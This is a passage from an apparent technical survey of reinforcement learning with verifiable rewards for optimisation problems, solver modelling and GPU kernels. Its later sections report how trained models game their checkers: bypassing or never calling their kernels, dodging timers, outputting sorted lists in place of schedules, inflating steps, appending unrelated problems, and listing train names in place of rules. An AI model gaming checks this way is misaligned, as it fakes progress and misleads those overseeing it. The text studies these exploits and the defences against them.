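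The abstract reports a gain of 28.8% over the fixed reward, which is a difference in percentage points. The quality ratio was 46.6%, compared with 17.8% for the fixed reward, or 2.6 times as high.

The result without a reference value needs more caution because the paper doesn't explain how that reward measured quality. The reported quality ratio of 25.6% is also identical to one that Li and colleagues had reported in *NP-ENGINE* for a model trained only on the travelling-salesman problem, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

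### Curriculum and replay

A curriculum presents easy instances first, then medium and hard ones. Li and colleagues compared training with and without one, using GRPO and two related algorithms, GSPO and GPG. They repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model and algorithm | Success rate: no curriculum → curriculum | Quality ratio: no curriculum → curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO | 80.8% → 93.1% | 37.4% → 46.6% |
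| 7B, GSPO | 78.2% → 83.4% | 36.6% → 42.1% |
| 7B, GPG | 85.8% → 88.6% | 32.6% → 32.7% |
| 14B, GRPO | 77.2% → 78.6% | 46.4% → 48.4% |

The curriculum helped in every case, but the large gain with GRPO on the smaller model was unusual. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' full method, curriculum replay, goes through the three difficulty levels several times, with fresh instances in each cycle, so that the model doesn't forget how to solve the easy ones. A single pass gave a success rate of 72.6% and a quality ratio of 30.9%. Replay raised these to 93.0% and 46.0%. In path planning, the success rate rose only from 96.5% to 98.0%, while the quality ratio rose from 21.1% to 28.9%. Since nearly all path-planning answers were feasible both times, the higher quality ratio is good evidence that the solutions themselves improved.

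Longer training may account for part of the gain. *NP-ENGINE* describes training on 5,000 examples for three epochs, while *Forge* describes three stages of 5,000 fresh instances, but the main results are the same. Neither version makes clear whether the single-pass run had as many updates as the replay run.

In more detailed tests on the travelling-salesman problem alone, changes to the training setup had very little effect on solution quality. Li and colleagues tried three mixtures of easy, medium and hard instances, each with and without a curriculum. Success rates were between 97% and 100%, and quality ratios were between 26.9% and 29.0%. The mixture with the most easy instances gave the best result, and the curriculum never changed the quality ratio by more than 0.8 percentage points. Even the model trained without a reference value produced feasible tours with an average quality ratio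 of 28%, about the same as the others.

A ratio of 29% corresponds to a tour about 3.4 times as long as the reference, so the model had learned to satisfy the constraint but not to find useful routes. The frequency dominance that Lin and colleagues describe is one possible reason, but nobody has tested this explanation on the Forge model.

### Reinforcement learning after copying a solver

Jiang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a much better optimiser, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to copy solutions made by a solver. Reinforcement learning then used at most 3,200 further instances per problem. Each cell below gives the share of feasible answers, followed by their average optimality gap. The last column gives these figures when the model samples eight answers and the best feasible one is kept.

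| Problem | Supervised training | With reinforcement learning | With best of eight as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89%, 2.30% | 91%, 2.32% | 100%, 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 54%, 2.32% | 92%, 4.25% | 100%, 1.85% |
| Vehicle routing | 59%, 6.02% | 80%, 8.27% | 100%, 4.53% |
| Independent set | 80%, 1.71% | 83%, 1.34% | 94%, 1.04% |
| Vertex cover | 98%, 2.41% | 98%, 2.39% | 100%, 1.29% |
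| Flow-shop scheduling | 100%, 2.22% | 100%, 2.12% | 100%, 1.03% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 100%, 11.01% | 100%, 10.94% | 100%, 8.20% |

Reinforcement learning made far more orienteering and vehicle-routing answers feasible, but the average gap among feasible answers grew. If we convert the gaps to approximate quality ratios and score infeasible answers as zero, average quality still rose from 53% to 88% for orienteering and from 56% to 74% for vehicle routing.

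On the last three problems, nearly every answer was feasible before reinforcement learning, so the changes in the gap are easy to interpret. The gap shrank by 0.1 points or less on each. The reward's optimality term therefore had almost no visible effect on solution quality. This may be partly because the supervised model was already close to the solver on two of the problems, but the third, job-shop scheduling, had plenty of room for improvement.

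### Did the routes get worse?

Jiang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the selection effect. In their view, the model learned to solve more instances and did not get worse at those it could already solve. As evidence, they report that Gap@K, the share of instances solved with a gap below K%, did not fall noticeably after reinforcement learning.

This evidence rules out a large decline but not a small one. A route whose gap grows from 2% to 4% still counts towards Gap@5. Newly feasible answers also add to Gap@K, so they can offset older answers that no longer count.

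As a rough check, if every instance that the supervised model solved stayed feasible with the same gap, the newly solved instances would need average gaps of 7.0% in orienteering and 14.6% in vehicle routing to produce the published averages. These gaps are larger than the trained model's single-answer averages on the largest test instances, with 70 to 100 locations, which were 4.4% and 11.8%. Gaps that large are possible, since the supervised model failed on these instances, but the answers to some previously solved instances may also have become worse.

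Their other evidence concerns constraint margins, which are the unused distance in orienteering and the unused truck capacity in vehicle routing. A negative margin means that the answer breaks the limit. Margins increased after reinforcement learning, which shows that the model had become better at staying within the limits. But if answers that were already feasible also gained margin, the change may have lowered their quality. For example, an orienteering route that ends well short of its distance limit may leave out a prize that the remaining distance would have allowed.

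The selection effect probably explains much of the increase in the gap, and extra caution may explain the rest. Comparing the two models on instances that both solved would settle the question, but Jiang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### What eight samples add

Sampling eight answers and keeping the best improved quality far more than reinforcement learning did. It cut the gap by about half on vertex cover and flow-shop scheduling, and from 10.94% to 8.20% on job-shop scheduling. It also made every answer feasible on six of the seven problems. The average time per instance rose from 5.6 to 9.8 seconds.

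Taking more samples helped further on the largest instances:

| Samples | Vehicle routing | Job-shop scheduling | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72%, 11.80% | 99%, 23.37% | 52%, 1.34% |
| 8 | 100%, 7.24% | 100%, 16.25% | 75%, 2.29% |
| 64 | 100%, 4.30% | 100%, 11.63% | 92%, 2.23% |

The independent-set column shows the selection effect. The average gap grew between one sample and eight, even though adding samples to an existing set can never make the best answer worse. With the extra samples, the model solved harder instances, whose larger gaps then entered the average.

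Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling partly substitute for each other. Jiang and colleagues found that the model trained with reinforcement learning needed fewer samples to reach a given reward than the model with supervised training alone. Choosing between more training and more sampling therefore depends partly on how often people will use the model, because training uses compute once, while sampling uses more for every instance.

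The full procedure also improved vehicle-routing results for other base models. It raised the share of feasible answers from 35% to 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62% to 100% for Gemma-2-9B, and reduced the gaps for both. These tests added reinforcement learning and best-of-eight sampling together, so they don't show how much each contributed. Specialised heuristics were still better at routing, with a gap of zero on the travelling-salesman problem and slightly better results than the reference on vehicle routing, where the language model's best-of-eight gap was 4.53%.

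### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its success rate rose from 36.2% to 78.6% and its quality ratio from 17.8% to 48.4%, so the average quality of its feasible answers rose from 49% to 62%. This looks like more progress in optimisation than the 7-billion-parameter model made. However, the larger model solved fewer instances, and the ones it solved may have been easier. Its quality ratio over all instances was only 1.8 points higher. The paper's limitations section still says that the team trained no 14-billion-parameter model, probably because the text dates from the earlier version.

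In more recent tests of frontier models, feasibility is sometimes harder to achieve than solution quality. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 business planning problems to solve directly, without a solver. GPT-5.2-pro had the highest success rate, at only 65.0%, but its feasible answers averaged 95.2% of the optimal quality. By contrast, the Forge-trained model had a success rate of 93.1%, but its feasible answers were at half the reference quality.

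Differences between the problems explain much of this contrast. Several Forge tasks have feasible answers that require no optimisation, such as visiting the cities in numerical order or giving every vertex of a graph its own colour. The business problems often combine several interacting constraints. In crew assignment, for example, a plan must cover every task with qualified workers while keeping their workloads balanced. The six models' average success rate on this problem was 0.8%.

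Average quality can also be high even when a model fails to optimise. Tso and colleagues point out that reaching 90 to 95% of the optimum is often straightforward once a solution is feasible. In their facility-location problems, 85% of answers were feasible on average, but none came within 0.1% of the optimal cost.

Feedback can raise feasibility without further training. On the 50 hardest tasks in *FrontierOR*, a system of agents running GPT-5.6-Sol revised existing programs using results from a development instance. On other instances of the same tasks, the share with feasible solutions rose from 65% to 96%, and the share within 1% of Gurobi's result rose from 54% to 80%. About 83% of the feasible solutions were within 1% of Gurobi's result both before and after revision, so most of the gain again came from finding feasible solutions to more instances.

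## Programs as answers: compiling, passing tests and running fast

A language model can also answer with a program, which the verifier has to run before it can score the result. The format term covers whether the program compiles or starts, the feasibility term whether its results are correct, and the optimality term how well it does on some measure such as speed. The feasibility check is often weaker for programs, because running one on a few inputs shows only that it works on those inputs. By contrast, adding up the weights settles whether a packing fits the knapsack.

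### Writing a model for a solver

Solvers such as Gurobi find optimal solutions to many planning problems once somebody has stated the variables, constraints and objective in code. In optimisation modelling, the language model writes that code from a plain English description.

*Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has to deliver at least 200 large tyres in as few trips as possible. A plane carries 10 tyres per trip for $1,000 and a truck carries 6 for $700. The budget is $22,000, and plane trips can't outnumber truck trips. The best plans take 26 trips, for example 12 by plane and 14 by truck.

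The reward has four terms:

| Term | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | reasoning, mathematical model and code are all in the required tags |
| Execution | 1 | the code runs |
| Accuracy | 2 | the objective value is within 0.01 of the known optimum |
| Bonus (second stage only) | 1 | the value is correct and the model uses an advanced technique, such as binary variables |

In the first stage, a well-formatted tyre program that crashes gets 0.5. One that runs but leaves out the limit on plane trips finds a plan with 20 trips and gets 1.5. A correct program gets 3.5. The accuracy term is all-or-nothing because the solver already optimises, so a result 1% away from the known optimum usually means the code encodes a different problem.

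The paper's abstract lists feasibility among the solver's feedback signals, but the formula has no feasibility term. The solver enforces every constraint in the code, so the main risk is that the code's constraints differ from those in the description. The accuracy term catches many of these errors, since leaving out a constraint often makes the result better than the correct answer. But if the tyre program leaves out the budget, the minimum is still 26 trips, so the program gets the full 3.5 even if its plan is 13 trips of each kind, which would exceed the budget at $22,100.

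The accuracy term also requires a known optimum for every training problem. Chen and colleagues had a language model write solutions under ten different prompts, ran the code and chose the answer with the most agreement. They measured agreement on the objective value, the direction of optimisation and the numbers of binary and integer variables. Some of these labels may be wrong, because one model can make the same mistake under different prompts.

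### What the two stages achieved

The first stage uses the first three terms to teach basic modelling. The second adds the bonus to encourage techniques that harder problems need. As written, the bonus would also reward a binary variable that does nothing, as long as the answer is correct.

The table shows accuracy on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures before training come from a separate experiment in the same paper.

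| Reward | NL4OPT | MAMO Easy | MAMO Complex | IndustryOR | OptMATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.7% | 81.9% | 17.1% | 19.0% | 4.1% | 37.6% |
| First-stage reward only | 96.7% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 26.9% | 58.7% |
| Second-stage reward only | 92.2% | 88.3% | 58.3% | 28.0% | 31.1% | 59.6% |
| Both stages | 96.3% | 90.0% | 62.1% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 62.1% |

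The trained model slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and averaged 61.0%. Either reward alone produced most of the gain. The ablation compares whole stages, so it doesn't show how much the format and execution terms contributed.

Chen and colleagues also changed the penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the language model, applying it to the mathematical model and the code but not to the reasoning. With no penalty at all, the share of OptMATH programs that ran fell from 88.1% to 72.5%, while accuracy fell only from 29.0% to 27.5%. Most of the additional crashes were therefore probably on problems that the language model would have got wrong anyway. One program crashed because its objective tested whether a decision variable was positive, which Gurobi's Python library doesn't allow.

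### Judging the steps as well as the answer

A flawed program can reach the right value by luck. *StepORLM* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-city travelling-salesman problem for which Qwen3 wrote a program without the constraints that rule out separate loops. The solver still returned the correct tour, because the best tour costs 158 and the cheapest pair of loops costs 161. If the link between cities G and H cost 53 instead of 49, the best tour would cost 162 and the program would return the pair of loops instead.

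StepORLM adds a second language model that reads the whole solution and marks each step as correct or incorrect. The model in training writes four solutions per problem, and a program compares them in pairs. If the solver confirms only one of the two answers, that solution wins and the pair has a weight of 1. Otherwise the solution with the larger share of steps marked correct wins, and the weight is the difference between the shares. As in Deb's feasibility-first rules, the secondary score, here the share of steps marked correct, cannot make a wrong answer beat a right one.

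Training then makes the winner $\tau_w$ more likely relative to the loser $\tau_l$ by minimising

$$-w \log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_w) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_l)]\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the pair, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. The correction for lucky answers is mild. In a nine-step solution with one bad step, the lucky program loses to a sound one with a weight of only 0.11, and it still beats every wrong answer with a weight of 1.

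The judge also learns from its own critiques, but only from those whose verdict agrees with the solver's result. If it correctly faults the five-city program, that verdict disagrees with the solver's result, so the filter would discard the kind of critique the method needs.

StepORLM raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks from 54.6% to 81.4%. Supervised training followed by one round of preference training reached 76.4%. Accuracy was 77.7% with a fixed judge and 78.0% with equally weighted preference pairs. None of these tests used the solver's verdict alone, so they don't isolate the value of judging steps. When the judge also chose among four finished solutions, accuracy rose to 85.6%, compared with 84.5% when solver execution guided the choice.

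*Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) tries to avoid needing either a known optimum or a separate judge. The model learns from what the solver returns for its own attempts, and it became more accurate this way than with outcome rewards alone.

### Three rewards for fast kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 tasks, each with a reference program written with the PyTorch library. The model must write a faster version with the same output. The benchmark compiles the new version, compares both programs' outputs on random inputs and times them.

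The speed-up $s$ is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. This is the Forge ratio for minimisation, with PyTorch's time as the reference value. PyTorch is often much slower than the fastest possible program, so the ratio can be well above 1.

Three teams have turned this into a reward. Let $C$ be 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, use $0.3C + Cs$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, use the speed-up alone, $Cs$, before some smoothing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, cap the speed-up at 3 and add a profiling term:

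$$R = C + C\min(s, 3) + C g$$

Here $g$ is the share of GPU time that the program spends in kernels written by the model.

The next table gives the rewards for three correct programs. The last column shows the probability of success above which trying to double the speed beats writing a safe program that runs at the reference speed. All the figures are original calculations.

| Reward | Same speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Break-even chance |
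|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 57% |
| CUDA-L1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Dr. Kernel without the profiling term | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 67% |
| Dr. Kernel, with $g$ near 0 for the safe program and 1 for the others | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50% |

The points for correctness discourage risk-taking, as Forge's infeasibility penalty does. The cap limits the damage from timing errors but also removes any reason to go from a threefold speed-up to a tenfold one.

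### Results and the scale of the speed term

Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B on 180 KernelBench tasks and tested it on 100 others. During training, the model wrote four successive versions of each kernel and saw the test results in between. A version's reward included the discounted scores of later versions, so a slow kernel that led to a fast one got some of the credit.

Training raised the share of test tasks with a correct kernel from 56% to 82%, with 16 attempts of eight versions each. The mean speed-up, counting unsolved tasks as zero, rose from 0.53 to 1.10. Dividing the mean speed-up by the share of tasks solved gives an average on solved tasks of 0.95 before training and 1.34 afterwards. A model trained to write only one version also solved 82% of tasks, but its average on them was 1.04, so learning to revise improved speed but not the success rate.

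Rewarding a kernel just for compiling or running taught the model to write kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. Chen and colleagues report no such problem with their execution term, perhaps because their base model already solved more than a third of the problems. Only 11% of QwQ-32B's attempts produced a correct kernel, even with eight versions each. Partial credit is most likely to leave a model stuck at partial solutions when correct ones are this rare.

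CUDA-L1 shows the model earlier programs with their measured speed-ups and asks it to compare them before writing a new one. On KernelBench, the mean speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold, compared with 2.41-fold and 1.33-fold when standard GRPO replaced the comparisons. CUDA-L1's mean is well above its median because a few speed-ups were very large, up to 120-fold. A 64-fold speed-up on one task mostly reflects an inefficient reference program, which built a full matrix from a diagonal and multiplied it by another matrix when scaling each row would have been enough.

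*DRTriton* (2026) compared ways of scaling the speed-up in the reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on KernelBench's single-operation tasks. With the plain speed-up, 32.0% of kernels were correct and 3.1% ran faster than the reference. Taking the logarithm raised these to 42.3% and 18.6%, and raising the speed-up to the power of 0.25 gave 38.1% and 14.4%. Both transformations compress large values, which stops a few huge speed-ups from dominating the update. The percentages suggest a test set of only about 97 tasks.

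### Tests sample the constraint

If a kernel gives wrong outputs on a fraction $q$ of random inputs, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1%, the kernel passes five tests 95% of the time but passes 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 tries. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the usual five inputs with 1,000 in CUDA-L1.

Testing a faulty program on more inputs of the same kind won't expose the error if its outputs are correct for all of them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a KernelBench task that subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that returns zero without reading its input passes. KernelBench's random inputs also miss errors that appear only with other data shapes or memory layouts.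 After adding tests aimed at suspected flaws, the researchers concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

Checkers can also accept wrong programs because they have to allow small numerical differences. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A loose tolerance lets real errors through too, but tightening it doesn't catch them all. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), KernelBench's original test accepted 2,472 of 2,638 kernels, but 1,487 of those failed a stricter verifier. With a tolerance a hundred times tighter for standard-precision numbers, KernelBench still accepted 1,263 kernels that the verifier rejected.

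Stricter checking can greatly reduce reported speed-ups. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) cites KernelBench-Verified, which added four hidden types of input and a tighter tolerance. The headline speed-up then fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is a slowdown. *Measuring the Checker* evaluates the checker itself by introducing small errors into correct kernels and counting how many it detects.

*AutoKernel* (2026) times a kernel only after it has passed five stages of testing:

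- a quick run on a small input
- eight to ten input sizes in three number formats
- extreme values that can cause numerical trouble
- three runs on the same input, which must agree exactly
- awkward dimensions, such as 1,023 instead of 1,024

These tests still cover only a sample of inputs, but they aim at places where kernels commonly fail.

### Correct outputs without the computation

A program can also pass every test by leaving the computation to PyTorch. In early experiments for *Kevin*, smaller models copied the reference program or called it from their own. Under the final Kevin score, an undetected copy would receive 1.3, and GRPO would reinforce it strongly if every other answer in the group failed. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger base model and gave zero to any answer that still used PyTorch's own operations.

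A program can contain a kernel that it never calls, and checking the program's text doesn't catch this. KernelGym, the training environment behind Dr. Kernel, records which of the model's kernels run and marks the program as incorrect if none do. Training stopped improving after about 50 steps without this check. When the 14-billion-parameter model trained with it, the share of programs on KernelBench's second level that never called their kernels fell from about 20% to 3%. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) checks each program before running it and rejects it if it bypasses the kernel. It times the remaining programs only after they pass every correctness test.

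### Noisy clocks and missing work

A program's running time can vary between runs because of other work on the GPU or data left in fast memory. Suppose 16 equally fast programs each have a timing error with a standard deviation of 5%. The fastest measured time will be about 9% below the average. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, these errors produce advantages as large as those from real differences in speed.

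CUDA-L1 reduces timing noise in several ways. Each candidate has a GPU to itself and runs alternately with the reference, in random order, for 30 minutes. The software divides the measurements into seven batches, discards the result if the batches disagree too much, and otherwise takes the median of their averages. It rounds the speed-up towards 1, so a program measured at 0.992 counts as equal to the reference. Any speed-up above 3, or more than twice the previous best, needs confirmation on a second GPU. Timing a group of 16 programs this way takes eight GPU-hours.

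The paper also limits standardised rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5. It justifies the limit by saying that a speed-up of 1.5 is already significant, but standardised rewards are in units of standard deviations, so the limit doesn't correspond to any fixed speed-up.

Averaging repeated runs can't correct a timer that stops before the work is finished. KernelBench timed only the GPU's main queue of work, and 82 of the 250 programs from an early version of CUDA-L1 moved work to other queues. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although moving the work didn't make the computation faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue. The final mean speed-up of 3.12-fold comes from a later system with other changes, so the new timer doesn't account for the whole drop from 18.

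Other programs returned a placeholder and did the computation only when the correctness test read the result, after timing had ended. The repaired benchmark requires an ordinary array with allocated memory before timing ends. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI system. An outside program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response, so postponed work either adds to the measured time or leaves the output wrong.

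### Correct kernels with trivial speed-ups

Even when the tests and timing are sound, a model can collect most of the reward by changing very little. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation. In one Dr. Kernel example, the model rewrote a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. Its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86% for the model's kernels in a better solution.

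The profiling term rewards this larger share. Liu and colleagues argue that the speed term is large enough to stop the model from increasing its share with inefficient code, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. A program that leaves nearly everything to PyTorch gets about 2.0, while one that replaces everything with the model's own kernels and runs at half the speed gets 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. Rewarding the slower program may still be useful early in training, since a slow complete rewrite can be a first step towards a fast one.

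They also filter the training data, dropping every program with a share below 30% and keeping all above 40%. Adding the profiling term and the filter raised the proportion of kernels at least 20% faster than the reference, which stabilising the training had not done.

The choice of reference matters as much as the reward. PyTorch's built-in compiler, torch.compile, combines operations automatically. The table shows the share of answers on KernelBench's second level that were correct and reached each speed.

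| Model | As fast as plain PyTorch | 20% faster | As fast as compiled PyTorch | 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 22.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the speedups of 20% or more disappeared when the kernels were compared with compiled PyTorch. Much of what the models had learned was therefore work that an existing compiler already does. Even against plain PyTorch, reinforcement learning added more small speedups than large ones. Among the 8-billion-parameter model's kernels that matched the reference, the share that were at least 20% faster fell from 64% before reinforcement learning to 43% afterwards.

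CUDA-L1 reports the opposite pattern. Its median speed-up was 1.72 over compiled PyTorch and 1.42 over plain PyTorch, which suggests that compiling slowed down many of the reference programs in that setup. The two teams used different GPUs and timing methods, so "faster than compiled PyTorch" may not mean the same thing in both papers.

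## How models exploit the weaker terms

Training raises whatever the verifier measures, so a model can gain reward without getting better at the task. With a three-part score, it can do this in three ways, each exploiting different terms.

| Exploit | Term | Knapsack example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting an easy term and neglecting the hard one | format or feasibility | pack item 0 alone, in a perfect layout |
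| Satisfying the checker without satisfying the constraint | feasibility | list item 3 four times, if the checker counts its weight once but its value every time |
| Gaming the reference or the measurement | optimality | change the stored reference from 26 to 4, then pack item 0 alone |

Packing only item 0 breaks no rule. The code works as written, but it gives too much reward for an easy success. Listing an item four times works only if the checker has a bug, and changing the reference works only if the model can access it.

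Splitting a reward into terms gives a model more to exploit, because each term has its own check and its own easiest way to score. It also makes exploitation easier to see if the designer plots each term separately. Suppose half of a model's packings are overfull and the rest reach 90% of the optimum, which gives an average Forge total of 0.70. If training turns every answer into item 0 alone, the total rises to 1.15 and looks like progress. Separate curves would show the share of feasible answers rising from 50% to 100% while their average quality falls from 90% to 15%.

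*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an exploit that an aggregate score hid. In its tasks, a program can check whether each reason a model cites for a decision mattered. When the verifier was too lenient, the model learned to pad its answers with extra reasons. It also padded its answers on other tasks, where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, hid the padding.

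### When sorting replaced scheduling

Alam and Rastogi produced a very clear case of a model collecting an easy term. Their scheduling problem asks for as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, then goes down the list and takes each one that starts after the last chosen one has ended. The table applies this method to their published example:

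| Activity | Ends | Starts | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 06:14 | 04:48 | yes |
| 1 | 07:24 | 06:09 | no, overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 08:23 | 07:13 | yes |
| 3 | 09:28 | 07:29 | no, overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 10:18 | 08:24 | yes |

The best schedule is 5, 2, 4. Sorting is the first step of the method, and the model already began many of its responses with a sorted list, so one experiment rewarded the sorting alone. A response earned 1 if its sorted list was in the correct order and 0 otherwise.

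Accuracy fell to nearly zero for both the number of activities and the schedule itself. The model had learned to give the whole sorted list as its final answer. In the example, that would be 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, where every activity overlaps with the next.

They then trained models on the sorting reward for 10, 20 or 30 updates, and on a reward for the correct number of activities for the rest of the 120 updates. The model with 10 updates of sorting recovered, but recovery was much harder after 20 or 30, and the model with 30 did not improve even on its training problems.

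The likely reason is that once nearly every rollout lists all the activities, nearly every group has only zero rewards and gives GRPO no signal. These runs used eight rollouts per problem, so if 1% of answers were correct, only about 8% of groups would contain a correct answer. The training also had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Such a penalty might have kept the model producing other kinds of answers.

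A reward with equal weights on sorting, the number of activities and the exact schedule restored accuracy. The resulting model was about as accurate as one rewarded for the schedule alone, whose most common answer was exactly right on 72% of test instances. But the combined reward did not improve sorting on the test set.

Sorting stayed poor even in models that scheduled well. Models rewarded for correct schedules wrote a fully correct sorted list only about 2% of the time, up from 0.2% before training. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the sorted list does not reliably determine the schedule. However, a list counts as correct only if every activity is in the right place, and a mistake among activities left out of the final schedule may not affect that schedule.

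Training with another of their partial-credit rewards reached 71%, almost the same as with the all-or-nothing version. This reward scored an answer by the share of the correct schedule it got right, counting from the start, with a small deduction for the wrong length. A model can get the maximum score only by finding the whole schedule, whereas it can get the full sorting reward without scheduling anything. A fixed reward for feasibility has the same flaw as the sorting reward, and Li and colleagues' model, trained with one, produced feasible but mostly very poor answers.

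The format term can cause the same problem. *COPO* (2025) describes how a model quickly learns the layout and neglects the reasoning when the layout is much easier. All the rollouts in a group then earn the same reward, and learning stops. Rewarding the easy term only when the hard one is also satisfied removes this incentive, but the model then earns fewer rewards early in training.

Models can also neglect format. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), models answering medical questions gave the answer too early or ignored the required structure. A composite reward aimed at these two behaviors made them less common in two 3-billion-parameter models while accuracy stayed good, although the sample was small.

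### Whether trained answers follow surface features

Alam and Rastogi looked for shortcuts on the longest increasing subsequence problem under all their training rewards, not only the one with the format bonus. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each model's reported length from features such as the list's range, the share of neighbouring pairs that increase and the length of the longest rising run.

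| Training reward | Variation explained ($R^2$) | Average error in predicted length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −0.002 | 2.75 |
| Correct length | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Exact rows | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Matching first rows | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Correct length plus format | 0.87 | 0.21 |

A good fit does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Rewarding the exact rows gave a better fit than rewarding the length, even though the model trained with the row reward found the right sequence far more often. Part of the jump in fit after training may also come from more consistent answers. If the untrained model gives different lengths for the same list on different attempts, no feature of the list can predict those differences.

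Comparing the two accuracy measures gives better evidence of a shortcut. The model rewarded for length produced the right length more often than the untrained model did, but was worse at finding the right rows. The study covers two problems and mainly one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Inflated steps, merged steps and appended problems

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found three more exploits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. Their verifier was a second language model, with 14 billion parameters, that judged each solution step by step and then gave a verdict. Such a verifier is easier to fool than an ordinary program, but two of the exploits relied mostly on arithmetic and could also work against a program that counts steps.

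One reward gave 60% of its weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps marked correct. The model began splitting simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between updates 80 and 270. With one wrong step, that growth adds only about 0.01 to the reward. But if every solution in a group gets the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO magnifies that difference. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four in the comparison.

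Another reward divided the credit for each step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a single step containing the whole solution could earn 1, so the model merged all its steps into one.

The worst exploit appeared when the reward was based only on the verifier's verdict, with no format rules. The model attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifier judged that one instead. With two of the three verifiers tested, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The third verifier, which gave no step-by-step judgements, was not exploited until about update 400.

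Format rules stopped the appending by giving no reward to a solution unless it had exactly one answer section and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer. They didn't stop the step inflation, which occurred under the 60/40 reward even though that reward already included them. Rahman and colleagues link the merged steps to the lack of a penalty on the number of steps. With the format rules in place, their best verifier raised average accuracy over six benchmarks to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for checking answers against the known solution, so a verifier with serious loopholes can still be useful once they are closed.

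### Satisfying the checker but not the constraint

The appended problems worked because the verifier judged the wrong part of the response. A learned judge can also wrongly accept a vague answer. In pilot runs for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a model learned after more than 500 updates to answer a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". A numerical comparison with the known count would have rejected this answer.

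Ordinary programs have the same weakness if they check only part of an answer. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to work out a twelve-digit answer, but the checker reads only the last two digits. Copying a hint that gets those two digits right gets the same reward as solving the task, so GRPO cannot favour the real solution.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural case. The model is given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find the rule that separates them, for example that eastbound trains have a red car. The checker only tests whether the rule gives each train the right label. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which does not generalize to new trains.

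To catch answers that list names instead of giving a rule, the team ran each answer a second time on a copy of the task with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of names fails. Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 passed 4 by listing names, and GPT-5 nano passed 368 that way. GPT-5 mini did so more than 80 times at its highest reasoning setting and never at its lowest. On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano found real rules for 3% and passed another 74% with lists.

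No model that the team classed as trained without RLVR used the shortcut. This comparison is only suggestive, since companies don't publish their full training methods and the models also differ in ability. The team got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with the original checker and another with the renamed tasks. With the original checker, the two scores separated after about 250 updates and were about 3.5 points out of 10 apart by update 500. The gap stayed near zero with the renamed tasks.

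Renaming works this way only for answers that should apply to more than one instance, such as rules or programs. A knapsack packing applies to only one instance, so the nearest equivalent would be to renumber the items, ask the model again and check whether the new packing is as good.

### Which checker errors matter

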